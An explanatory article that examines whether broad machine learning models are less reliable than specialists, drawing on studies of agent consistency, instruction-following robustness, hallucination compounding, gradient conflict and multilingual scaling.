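# Is There a Reliability Cost to Generality in Machine Learning Systems?

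## What makes a system general, and which comparisons show a cost

A general machine learning model is trained on many kinds of task and can do them. A specialist is a model or product built or adapted for one task or field. The reliability cost of generality, sometimes called a generality tax, is the reliability a system loses on a task because it is broad. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is and whether it is inevitable.

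Whether generality makes a system less reliable matters most to someone who needs it for a single job. A clinic that wants summaries of its consultations has no use for a model's skill at sonnets or tax law, and if that skill brings more errors into the summaries, the clinic should look for something narrower. *DBES* (2026), a study of specialization inside large models, notes that outputs in healthcare, law and finance have to meet strict standards of terminology and fact. Developers often respond by adapting a broad model to the field. Many specialist systems are therefore built on general models, which makes the comparison between specialists and generalists less clear.

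Broad models can also use more energy and memory and respond more slowly, and *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) counts these among the intrinsic costs of generality. They may matter a great deal to a buyer, but they are separate from the reliability cost because they don't make an answer wrong.

### Basic terms

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of parameters and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models.

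Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text, which produces a base model. Because a base model is trained to continue text rather than answer questions, developers usually add instruction training on examples of requests and good responses. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a hospital's radiology reports. The model being fine-tuned is called the starting model, and it may be a base model or one that already follows instructions. A prompt is the text that a user or operator gives the model, and improving it does not change the model's parameters.

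### Three senses of generality, and size

People call a system general when its training data covers many kinds of material, when it can do many kinds of task, or when its operator lets it handle many kinds of request (its deployment scope). A model can be broad in one of these senses and narrow in another. For example, a chatbot that an airline confines to baggage questions has broad training data and broad ability but a narrow deployment scope. Broad data also doesn't guarantee broad ability, since a small model can be trained on many kinds of material and still do few tasks well.

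Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give breadth of ability a formal definition. Let Q be a probability distribution over tasks, and let f_M(t), a number between 0 and 1, be the performance of model M on task t. The generality of M is then its expected performance when Q supplies the task:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

They offer this definition as a replacement for "intelligence", which they consider too unstable a concept to measure. It makes generality relative to a list of tasks, Q, so changing Q may change the ranking of models. An average over the list also gives little information about performance on any one task. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a web agent (a model that acts on websites) that succeeded on 43.1% of tasks overall, but on 61.3% of social-forum tasks and 14.6% of content-management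 tasks.

Size, whether measured by the number of parameters or the amount of computation used in training, is also distinct from generality. The two are easy to confuse because the broadest models have usually also been very large. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, meaning roughly those that competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training computation as a simple test. A model that generates language, or images or video from text, is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. The guidelines call computation "an imperfect proxy for generality" and give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with ten times that amount, which is still not general-purpose if transcription is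 all it does well.

Larger models do not reliably perform better on a given kind of work. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), which tested models that operate a computer's or phone's interface, ranked the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL above the 32-billion version. So when a small specialist loses to a much larger general model, the result may have nothing to do with breadth.

### Four comparisons

For a task t, write R_t for a system's reliability on it. R_t might be plain accuracy, but it might equally be consistency over repeated attempts or freedom from severe errors. The cost of generality on that task is

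C_t = R_t(narrow system) − R_t(broad system).

A positive value means the broad system is less reliable, and a negative value means it is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar quantity, the "Generalizability Cost", which is the specialist's accuracy minus the generalist's, averaged over all tasks. They illustrate the trade-off with a hypothetical booking agent that is 95% accurate on flights as a specialist but 80% accurate once it also books hotels and restaurants. The average suits a developer who must serve every task, but it can mislead a buyer such as an airline, because a 15-point loss on flights and a 15-point gain on hotels average to zero even though flight booking has become less accurate.

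The formula leaves open which narrow system and which broad system to use. There are four reasonable choices.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Allowed to differ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Architecture, size and data for task t | Whether training also covered other tasks | Does breadth itself do harm? |
| Best-available | The task | Everything else, including budget | Which existing system should a buyer choose? |
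| Before and after fine-tuning | The starting model | Further training on narrow data | What does adapting this model gain? |
| Wide and narrow deployment scope | Every parameter | What the system may handle | Does restricting use prevent failures? |

The matched comparison comes closest to isolating a cause, but it is also the hardest to run at the largest scale, since few developers would train a second model of the same size just to do one job. The two models can be given the same data for task t, in which case the general model sees more data in total, or the same total amount of data, in which case it sees less of t. Here, "matched" means the same data for t, which is more favorable to the general model.

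*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general model need not do worse than a specialist in a matched comparison. The theorem concerns excess loss, which is how far the best next-token prediction that a model's internal representation allows falls short of the best prediction possible. Excess loss cannot be negative, so a general model that has none over the whole mixture of tasks also has none on any single task in the mixture, and no specialist can beat it there. A real model with limited capacity will probably not meet this condition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) starts from that limit and argues that tasks which compete for capacity will harm one another. The two positions are compatible, since the theorem covers only models with no excess loss over the mixture.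 How much worse generality makes an actual model, if at all, has to be measured.

Fine-tuning comparisons are much easier to run, but people tend to read too much into them. *ChessArena* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, further training on chess and found a large improvement in its play. This is good evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence that the starting model's breadth had been holding it back, because the fine-tuned model had also learned much more about chess. It is also unclear how much further training a model can undergo and still be "the same model". For legal purposes, the European Commission sets a high threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

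### A historical example: BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Before large pre-trained models, it was normal to build one model per task. A bank might have one for credit risk and another for fraud, and Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) observe in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that nobody expected the credit model to summarize an earnings call. Pre-trained models gradually replaced this arrangement. The early ones were small, and Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) recall in *From Medprompt to o1* that pre-training on the literature of a single field was crucial at the time. Larger general models then outperformed the field-specific ones on medical exams without field-specific pre-training.

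The same change happened in finance within a few months in 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy et al., 2023) trained a 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture that was 51% financial text. The model averaged 62.5 out of 100 on five public finance tasks. Three general models of the time, with 20, 66 and 176 billion parameters, averaged between 51.9 and 54.4. On this evidence, breadth lowered the average score by at least 8 points, even for a general model over three times as large.

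Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, then ran OpenAI's GPT-4, a newer general model, on the same tasks. GPT-4 scored 76.5 against BloombergGPT's 43.4 on questions about company earnings reports, and 86.0 against 82.2 on classifying news headlines. It scored lower, 56.7 against 60.8, on picking out the names of people, places and organizations. BloombergGPT had not changed, but anyone who measured a cost of generality in March would have measured a benefit on most of these tasks by the summer.

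Other specialists sometimes scored higher than BloombergGPT. On headlines, Li and colleagues list a fine-tuned version of BERT, a far smaller language model, at 95.4. GPT-4 was 4 points ahead of BloombergGPT on this task but 9 points behind BERT. On names, an older statistical method scored 82.7 when trained on similar financial documents but 17.2 when trained on text from elsewhere. A specialist's lead can therefore depend on training text that very closely matches the text it is used on.

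Hasan and colleagues offer a useful way to picture the reversal, relating accuracy A, generality G and simplicity S by S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β, where α and β are positive constants. Each value of S gives a curve along which more generality means less accuracy. A developer who accepts a more complex model moves to an outer curve and can have more of both. They place GPT-4 on such a curve. The models in a matched comparison should lie on the same curve, while those in a best-available comparison may lie on different ones. The trade-off is built into the formula, so the formula is not evidence for it. None of the 2023 comparisons was truly matched, because the models differed in data and design as well as breadth, and nearly half of BloombergGPT's training text was general.

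### Four test cases

A chess engine is narrow in all three senses, and the best-available comparison in chess has shown a very large cost to generality. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that specialized engines such as Stockfish would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated language models in Elo, the standard scale of chess strength, on which grandmasters typically score 2500 or above. The best model it tested, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, scored about 758. General models have improved since then, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a significant jump from one generation of Gemini models to the next.

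The cause of the gap is unclear. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a model of the Llama family, a language-model design, on chess and estimated its rating at 2630, so the design can support strong play. A matched test would need a broad model trained on the same games, and neither paper includes one. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* also cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker general model than o3, so the ratings probably depend heavily on how an experimenter presents the game.

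Hybrid systems are even harder to classify. Queen, a Princeton model covered in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), joins a small language model to a network from a chess engine and explains its moves in words. Its Elo rating is 2697, compared with 2987 for the engine network alone and 514 for the language model alone. Queen is evidence that adding language lowers the rating by 290 points, or that a language model can gain more than 2,000 from a specialist component, depending on which part is removed for the comparison. It seems best to call the whole system a specialist and to say which part is general.

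Whether a hurricane-forecasting model counts as general depends on the standard used. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model trained only for weather from the general-purpose category, however much computation its training used. Yet a forecaster could consider such a model broad if it was trained on all kinds of weather worldwide. The forecaster would learn very little from comparing it with a chatbot, and much more from a matched comparison with a model trained only on tropical storms.

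Medical products built on a general language model are specialized, but the underlying model may be as broad as any other. If such a product beats a general chatbot, that is not evidence for narrow training data, because both systems were trained on broad data. The developer may not have changed the model at all. Medprompt, a method that Nori and colleagues describe, chose relevant worked examples for GPT-4's prompt, had the model reason step by step and took a majority vote over several runs. This cut errors on a set of medical exam questions by nearly half without changing any of the model's parameters, so the errors it removed were not an unavoidable result of the model's breadth.

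A general chatbot restricted to refunds differs from the same chatbot without that restriction only in deployment scope. The two may well reply identically to a routine refund request, in which case C_t is zero. Any benefit of the restriction would appear in how the bot handles other messages, such as requests for legal advice or attempts to talk it into a discount. Researchers comparing scopes therefore have to state whether they count only refund requests or all incoming messages. The choice matters at the volumes companies now handle. The customer-service bot of the payments company Klarna, one of Hasan and colleagues' examples, handled 2.3 million chats in one month of early 2024. At that rate, a failure that occurs in one chat in ten thousand would happen about 230 times a month.

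## Reliability is not the same as accuracy

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right, and researchers usually measure it with one attempt per task. Two systems with equal accuracy can still differ a lot in how dependable they are. One may fail unpredictably, while the other fails on the same few requests every time, so its operator can learn to send those requests to a person. Their failures may also differ in severity, as when one system misfiles a document and the other deletes it. The cost of generality C_t therefore depends on which property R_t stands for. A broad system could match a narrow one on accuracy but do worse on another property that matters more to the buyer.

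### Four dimensions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. They found four concerns that recur in how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making judge their equipment, and turned these into twelve metrics.

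| Dimension | Meaning | How Rabanser and colleagues measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs of a task turn out alike | Agreement between runs in outcome, in the actions taken and in cost |
| Robustness | Changes that should not matter do little harm | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes or rewording, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Confidence is a good guide to success | The agent's stated confidence against its actual results |
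| Safety | Failures do limited damage | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the breaches are |

Safety here covers only the damage that failures do in ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. Consistency is also defined more narrowly than in some other work, where a model counts as inconsistent if its answers change when a user rewords the request. Rabanser and colleagues classify that as a robustness problem.

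The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety, which is reported separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well on 99% of tasks and does catastrophic damage on the other 1% would still have a high average.

The most important of the consistency metrics is outcome consistency. Suppose an agent attempts each of T tasks several times, and let p_t be the share of attempts at task t that succeed. Then

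C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)².

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The variance is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With five attempts, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that fails all five attempts also scores 1, so a high score does not always mean that the agent succeeds at the task.

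An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task without a unanimous result, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the team publishes its results. Consistency figures from the preprint are therefore not comparable with the final ones.

### Two models with 97% accuracy

Under two other measures, a model gets no credit for a task it fails on every attempt. pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves on all k. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the task's expected contribution is 1 − (1 − p)^k to pass@k and p^k to pass^k. pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can run tests on each attempt and keep one that works, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds unattended should care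 about pass^k.

Two models can both be 97% accurate but fail in different ways. An erratic model has a 3% chance of failing each time it attempts any task. A steady model always solves the same 97% of tasks and never solves the other 3%.

| | Erratic model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| pass@4 | over 99.99% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% |
| pass^20 | 54.4% | 97% |
| Outcome consistency over many runs | 0.88 | 1 |

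These are the two extremes, so any model with 97% accuracy has a pass^4 between 88.5% and 97%, depending on how strongly its errors concentrate on particular tasks. If the erratic model were a general one and the steady model a specialist, generality would lower pass^4 by 8.5 points without lowering accuracy.

The steady model isn't necessarily the better choice. A majority vote over three attempts would raise the erratic model's accuracy to about 99.7% but wouldn't change the steady model's. However, the steady model's operator can find the 3% of cases it gets wrong and plan around them, which may matter more for a service that answers each customer once and can't check the answer.

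### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended assistant tasks that can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the agent has to follow a company's policy while it changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each model on every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random, and after each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

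Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where the tracker reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. A single model's consistency can also differ between tasks. Princeton's *Agent* page lists GPT-5.5's consistency as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

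The overall score rose slowly partly because of how the researchers built it. Robustness is a ratio, so an agent that solves very few tasks gets a perfect score if it still solves those few when its tools fail. Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for robustness to faults, including the least accurate one, which solved only 16.7% of tasks. A component that starts at its maximum can't improve. The components that had room to rise are more informative. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably. Agents got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed modest throughout.

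Agents handled tool failures better than reworded requests. Most recovered well from timeouts and malformed data, but some lost a good deal of accuracy when the same request contained typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to an entirely different web search.

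This is a hint that a general model becomes more dependable when its job is narrow and well structured. If so, the benefit comes from narrowing the job, since the model is the same in both cases. The evidence is weak because the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how the researchers ran them.

How much this matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

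### Easy questions, repeated and reworded

A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one could object that reliability needs no separate study. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at the limit of perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. At 99.9% accuracy, pass^4 cannot fall below 99.6%, so measuring reliability separately would add little. The best models score roughly 97% on some very easy questions, and at that accuracy pass^4 can be as low as 88%.

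*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, each with a seed prompt and three close variants.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently on every variant in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the looser test, which requires at least one success. Their failures were therefore mostly lapses on tasks they could do, as with the erratic model above. Across the benchmark, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving models more time to reason helped much less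 there than on text and symbols.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and the failure had to look absurd to an ordinary observer. The benchmark is therefore a collection of known weak spots. It is good evidence that high single-attempt accuracy can hide inconsistency, but it can't reliably indicate how often a typical user would see a failure.

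Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, started instead from an existing benchmark, IFEval, on which leading models already scored very well. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each prompt they generated nine "cousins". Three reword the request, three add a requirement compatible with the original one, and three change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450". In the extended benchmark, IFEval++, a model passes a test case only if it gets all ten prompts right.

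GPT-5 had the best result of the 46 models tested, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the sets of ten. If its errors had been independent and the cousin prompts no harder than the originals, it would have passed only about 66% of the sets. If all its errors had fallen in the same sets, it would have passed 95.9%. GPT-5 is therefore between the erratic model and the steady one. Small changes can cause failures. In a pilot experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from 600 words to 610 made many test cases fail.

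A model's accuracy rank also didn't always match its reliability rank. Among the open models, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came 17th on the original prompts but 7th on the sets of ten. A buyer who chose between these models by IFEval accuracy could have picked a less reliable one.

### Size and consistency

Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were generally better in calibration, robustness and safety, but that smaller models often had equal or higher consistency. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

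One reason for caution about this result is that the researchers could not control randomness in the same way for every model. They set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero where they could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer this setting, so they ran at their defaults. Six of the ten larger models in the study were reasoning models, while the study lists none of the five small ones as such. Some of the extra variation may come from this difference.

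The other reason is the formula for outcome consistency. If an agent's accuracy is a, its score cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². An agent at 16.7% accuracy must score at least 0.44, however erratic it is, whereas an agent at 50% could score zero. A weak agent can therefore look consistent because it reliably fails. The scores on the tracker fit this pattern quite well. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87, the one at 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55, and the least accurate agent scores 0.80. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* ranking, an agent with 34.7% accuracy and one with 71.5% have the same outcome consistency, 0.70. Outcome consistency is therefore only partly independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it.

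IFEval++ counts only success, and the pattern mostly disappears under that measure. Larger models generally did better, with some exceptions, such as the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 beating the 32-billion version. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, passed only 22.2% of the sets of ten. IFEval++ tests single answers rather than long chains of actions, so its results don't refute the Princeton finding, but they do suggest that the advantage of small models depends on counting consistent failure as a kind of reliability.

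*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the stronger claim that hallucinations compound faster within a long answer when the model is bigger. Hallucinations are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Chakrabarti tested 11 models from three families and measured the hallucination rate at the start of an answer and its relative rise by the end. On one set of open-domain questions, the starting rate fell from 63.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 11.1% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The relative rise grew from 13.9% to 152.8%.

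The word "inversely" in the title should be read with care, because the large model gets worse faster but is still far more accurate at the end. Taken at face value, those figures imply a hallucination rate at the end of an answer of about 72% for the small model and about 28% for the large one. Over whole answers, 75.2% of the large model's claims were supported, compared with 37.1% of the small model's. A relative rise also tends to look bigger when the starting rate is low.

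Chakrabarti also estimates how many times more likely a hallucination is after another hallucination than after a true claim. This ratio rose from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter one, while the chance of a hallucination after a true claim fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying these figures shows that the chance of a hallucination after another hallucination also fell, from about 0.80 to 0.50. A user reading a long answer is still better off with the larger model, but should perhaps trust the end of the answer less than the beginning.

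The compounding itself seems real. In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This removed 35% to 74% of the later hallucinations in the six models tested. Because the method requires running a better model alongside the weaker one, it tests the cause but is not a practical remedy.

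An earlier paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024), tested models with different wordings and with questions that people find easier or harder. It found that larger models became more capable but also answered confidently when wrong. Those models are now more than two years old, and the Princeton finding that calibration has improved in recent models suggests that confident error, at least, is not an inevitable result of size.

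### Unreliable general models and the cost of generality

The 15 models in the Princeton study are all general, as are those in *Humanity's First Exam* and IFEval++. Without results for a specialist, these studies supply only one of the two numbers needed for C_t. They show that general models are unreliable in ways that accuracy scores don't capture, but not that generality is the cause.

A specialist might have the same faults, since it may also run on a language model that picks tokens at random and may be just as sensitive to wording. Some specialists are very fragile, such as the older statistical method for finding names in financial documents when it was trained on text from other sources.

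Comparing models of different sizes also cannot show whether generality reduces reliability, because models in one family tend to have similarly broad training and differ mainly in their number of parameters. If the larger ones are less consistent, that suggests size reduces consistency, and a large specialist might have the same problem.

Some unreliability belongs to the task and would affect any model. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for a task as

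R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y),

where X is the input, Y is the desired output, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before one sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. If the input settles the answer, as in arithmetic, R* is 1. If the right answer also depends on something the input leaves out, R* is lower, and Majumdar proves that no model can exceed it, whatever its size or design.

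The ceiling is the same for general models and specialists that receive the same input. A medical product connected to a patient's records may well be more reliable than a chatbot that sees only the question, but the reason could be that the records raise the ceiling, as they would for a general model. Majumdar distinguishes this kind of shortfall, which more information can remove, from the kind that arises because the task has no single right answer, as in creative writing. Narrowing a model's training would not help with either kind.

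Among these studies, a small experiment by Dong and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of narrowing a model. They further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on one of two datasets. Training on a general collection of instructions slightly lowered its score on the sets of ten. Training on prompts that resembled the benchmark's own, with answers chosen because they met the requirements, steadily raised the score to above 45%. Targeted training evidently improved reliability on the task, but, as with the language model that ChessArena trained on chess, the gain is only weak evidence that breadth had been limiting the model's reliability.

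Dong and colleagues also improved reliability without further training. They had a model answer each prompt several times and used a program to pick an answer that met the requirements. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, outperformed the best open model in the study, which has 70 billion. This method works only where a program can check the answer, but it shows that much of the unreliability could be removed without making the model less general.

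A direct test would be fairly simple to design. The Princeton protocol only requires a system to attempt each task repeatedly, under normal and altered conditions, and state its confidence afterwards. A developer of a specialist airline agent could run the protocol on the same 26 τ-bench tasks as the general models and obtain C_t separately for each of the four dimensions. The developer would also need a matched comparison to learn whether breadth caused any difference.

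## How learning many tasks can hurt performance on one

A matched comparison can show that breadth made a model worse at a task, but not why. Researchers call this effect interference, or negative transfer. They usually attribute it to tasks pushing the same parameters in opposite directions during training, or to the model being too small to learn all the tasks well. Other tasks can also help if they teach the model something useful for the task at hand, so the net effect of breadth can be a loss or a gain.

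### Gradient conflict

A model learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, where the loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. With two tasks, A and B, it usually adds their gradients, g_A and g_B, and moves against the sum. The standard test for conflict is the cosine of the angle between the two:

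cos θ = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. When it is negative, a small gradient descent step on one task's loss hurts the other task.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss gradients for tasks A and B are g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (−2, 1). Lowering the first parameter reduces A's loss but raises B's, while lowering the second reduces both. The dot product of the gradients is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, and their cosine is about −0.71. With a small step size η, a step for A alone would lower A's loss by 10η, and a step for B alone would lower B's loss by 5η. The joint step moves against the sum of the gradients, (1, 2), which lowers A's loss by only 5η and doesn't lower B's.

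The PCGrad method removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other task's gradient, then adds the results. In this example the sum becomes (0.5, 3.5), which lowers A's loss by 5η and B's by 2.5η. Gradient conflict is therefore partly caused by the training method, and it can hurt even a model large enough to do both tasks.

Conflict between tasks can be hard to identify in practice, as a small study of metal alloys shows. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (Kang, 2025) compared separate networks, each trained to predict one of three properties of an alloy from its composition, with a joint network that shared its first layers among the three tasks. Both approaches used the same data for each task. Joint training lowered R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, from 0.897 to 0.844 for electrical resistance and from 0.832 to 0.694 for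 hardness.

Kang attributes much of this loss to gradient conflict, but the measured cosines between task gradients averaged almost exactly zero, so on average a step for one task neither helped nor hurt the others. The abstract gives angles of 66–75°, which don't match these cosines and would mean mild agreement. Many individual steps could still have conflicted, and PCGrad did raise R² for hardness from 0.761 to 0.855 in a later experiment with different task weights. But it also slightly lowered R² for resistance, so some of the gain may have come from giving hardness more influence.

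The amount of data per task seems to have mattered more. Kang had 52,388 measurements of resistance and only 800 of hardness, so resistance dominated the training. Cutting the resistance data to 5,000 measurements raised the joint network's R² for hardness from 0.668 to 0.866. A network trained only on hardness reached 0.868 in one of the experiments, so most of the joint network's loss on hardness came from the imbalance.

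### Limited capacity

Even with perfect training, a model of fixed size can represent only a limited amount of information. If it has to perform many tasks, it may have to leave out details that matter to only one of them.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* gives a simple mathematical account of which details a model should drop. Suppose a model treats two situations alike, and that telling them apart would improve its predictions by an average of G bits per token. If capacity has a price of β per bit, the distinction is worth keeping when

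G > β h(λ),

where λ is the probability of one situation given that one of the two holds, and h(λ) is the number of bits needed to record which one it is. If the two are equally likely, h(λ) is 1.

G, the improvement in prediction from keeping a distinction, is averaged over all the training text, which puts a general model at a disadvantage. The paper assumes that a model keeps a distinction only if G exceeds some threshold, and does not derive this threshold from how training works. If distinguishing two drugs improves predictions by 0.2 bits per token in medical text and by nothing elsewhere, a model trained only on medical text should keep the distinction at any threshold below 0.2. If only 5% of a general model's text is medical, G falls to 0.01, so the general model should keep the distinction only at a threshold below 0.01. A larger model would probably have a lower threshold, and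 a small model would probably lose rare distinctions first.

In *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained embedding models, which turn text, images and video into lists of numbers so that a search system can match them. They trained models of different capacities, each once on a full mixture of tasks (the generalists) and once on a single task (the specialists). The generalists did worse than the specialists, but the gap shrank as total capacity grew. The comparison is close to matched, but the specialists were narrow only in their last stage of training, because embedding models of this kind start from a general pre-trained model.

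The capacity explanation predicts a shrinking gap, but so does gradient conflict if larger models have fewer conflicts. A further experiment, by Cui and colleagues, counts somewhat against conflict. Their main model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, which adds capacity with little extra computation. When they penalized it for using the same sub-networks for conflicting tasks, its score on a benchmark of 78 tasks rose only from 69.5 to 69.8. If conflict had been the main problem, the penalty should have helped more, unless it failed to separate the tasks.

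Extra parameters alone did not help. Cui and colleagues also took an ordinary model with about 2 billion parameters and copied parts of it to make many sub-networks. The expanded model scored 63.1, slightly below the original's 63.6. A model that already had its sub-networks during pre-training scored 70.4, though better pre-training may explain part of that lead. Extra capacity probably reduces interference only if the model has trained enough to use it.

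### Transfer between tasks

Transfer is the opposite of interference, and occurs when training on one task improves performance on another, as when learning Spanish helps a model with Portuguese. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients is positive, so a gradient step for either task also lowers the other's loss. Transfer also saves capacity, because two tasks that need the same feature can share it.

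People are not always good at guessing which tasks will help each other. Resistance and hardness both depend on the atoms in an alloy, but Kang found that training a network on resistance did not help it predict hardness. Kang trained the network's first layers on tens of thousands of resistance measurements and reused them for hardness. R² was 0.860, compared with 0.868 for a network trained from scratch on the hardness data. Kang suggests that the two properties depend on composition through different mathematical relationships.

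Languages provide much more evidence. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on pairs of languages with models trained on one, and scored how much the second language helped or hurt. The score is zero if a model trained half on each language needs exactly twice as many tokens in total to reach the single-language model's loss. A positive score means the second language helped (transfer), and a negative score means it hurt (interference).

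One study scored how much languages helped each other, measuring 80 pairs directly and estimating the remaining pairs among 38 languages. Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, but average scores were negative, at −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it gained in return.

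### The cost of adding languages

Training one model on many languages is the best-measured case of breadth. Researchers have long observed that adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually makes it worse at each of them, which they call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured this in a series of 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the following law:

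L = L∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β

- L is the model's loss on one language, so lower is better.
- L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of data or model size would remove.
- K is the number of languages.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens in the language, so total data is K × D if every language has an equal share.
- A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the results.
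- φ shows how the need for capacity changes with the number of languages, and ψ does the same for the need for data in each language.

The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that adding languages increases the part of the loss that comes from limited model size, while the negative ψ means that transfer from the added languages reduces the part that comes from limited data.

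If a model stays the same size while the number of languages quadruples, and each language keeps the same amount of data, the size term rises by about 16% (4^0.11 ≈ 1.16) and the data term falls by about 5%. The model gets worse at a language only if that language's size term is more than about a third as large as its data term. This is more likely for a small model or for a language with plenty of text. A language with little text may gain. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies show much the same pattern, with low-data languages benefiting up to a point and high-data languages usually suffering.

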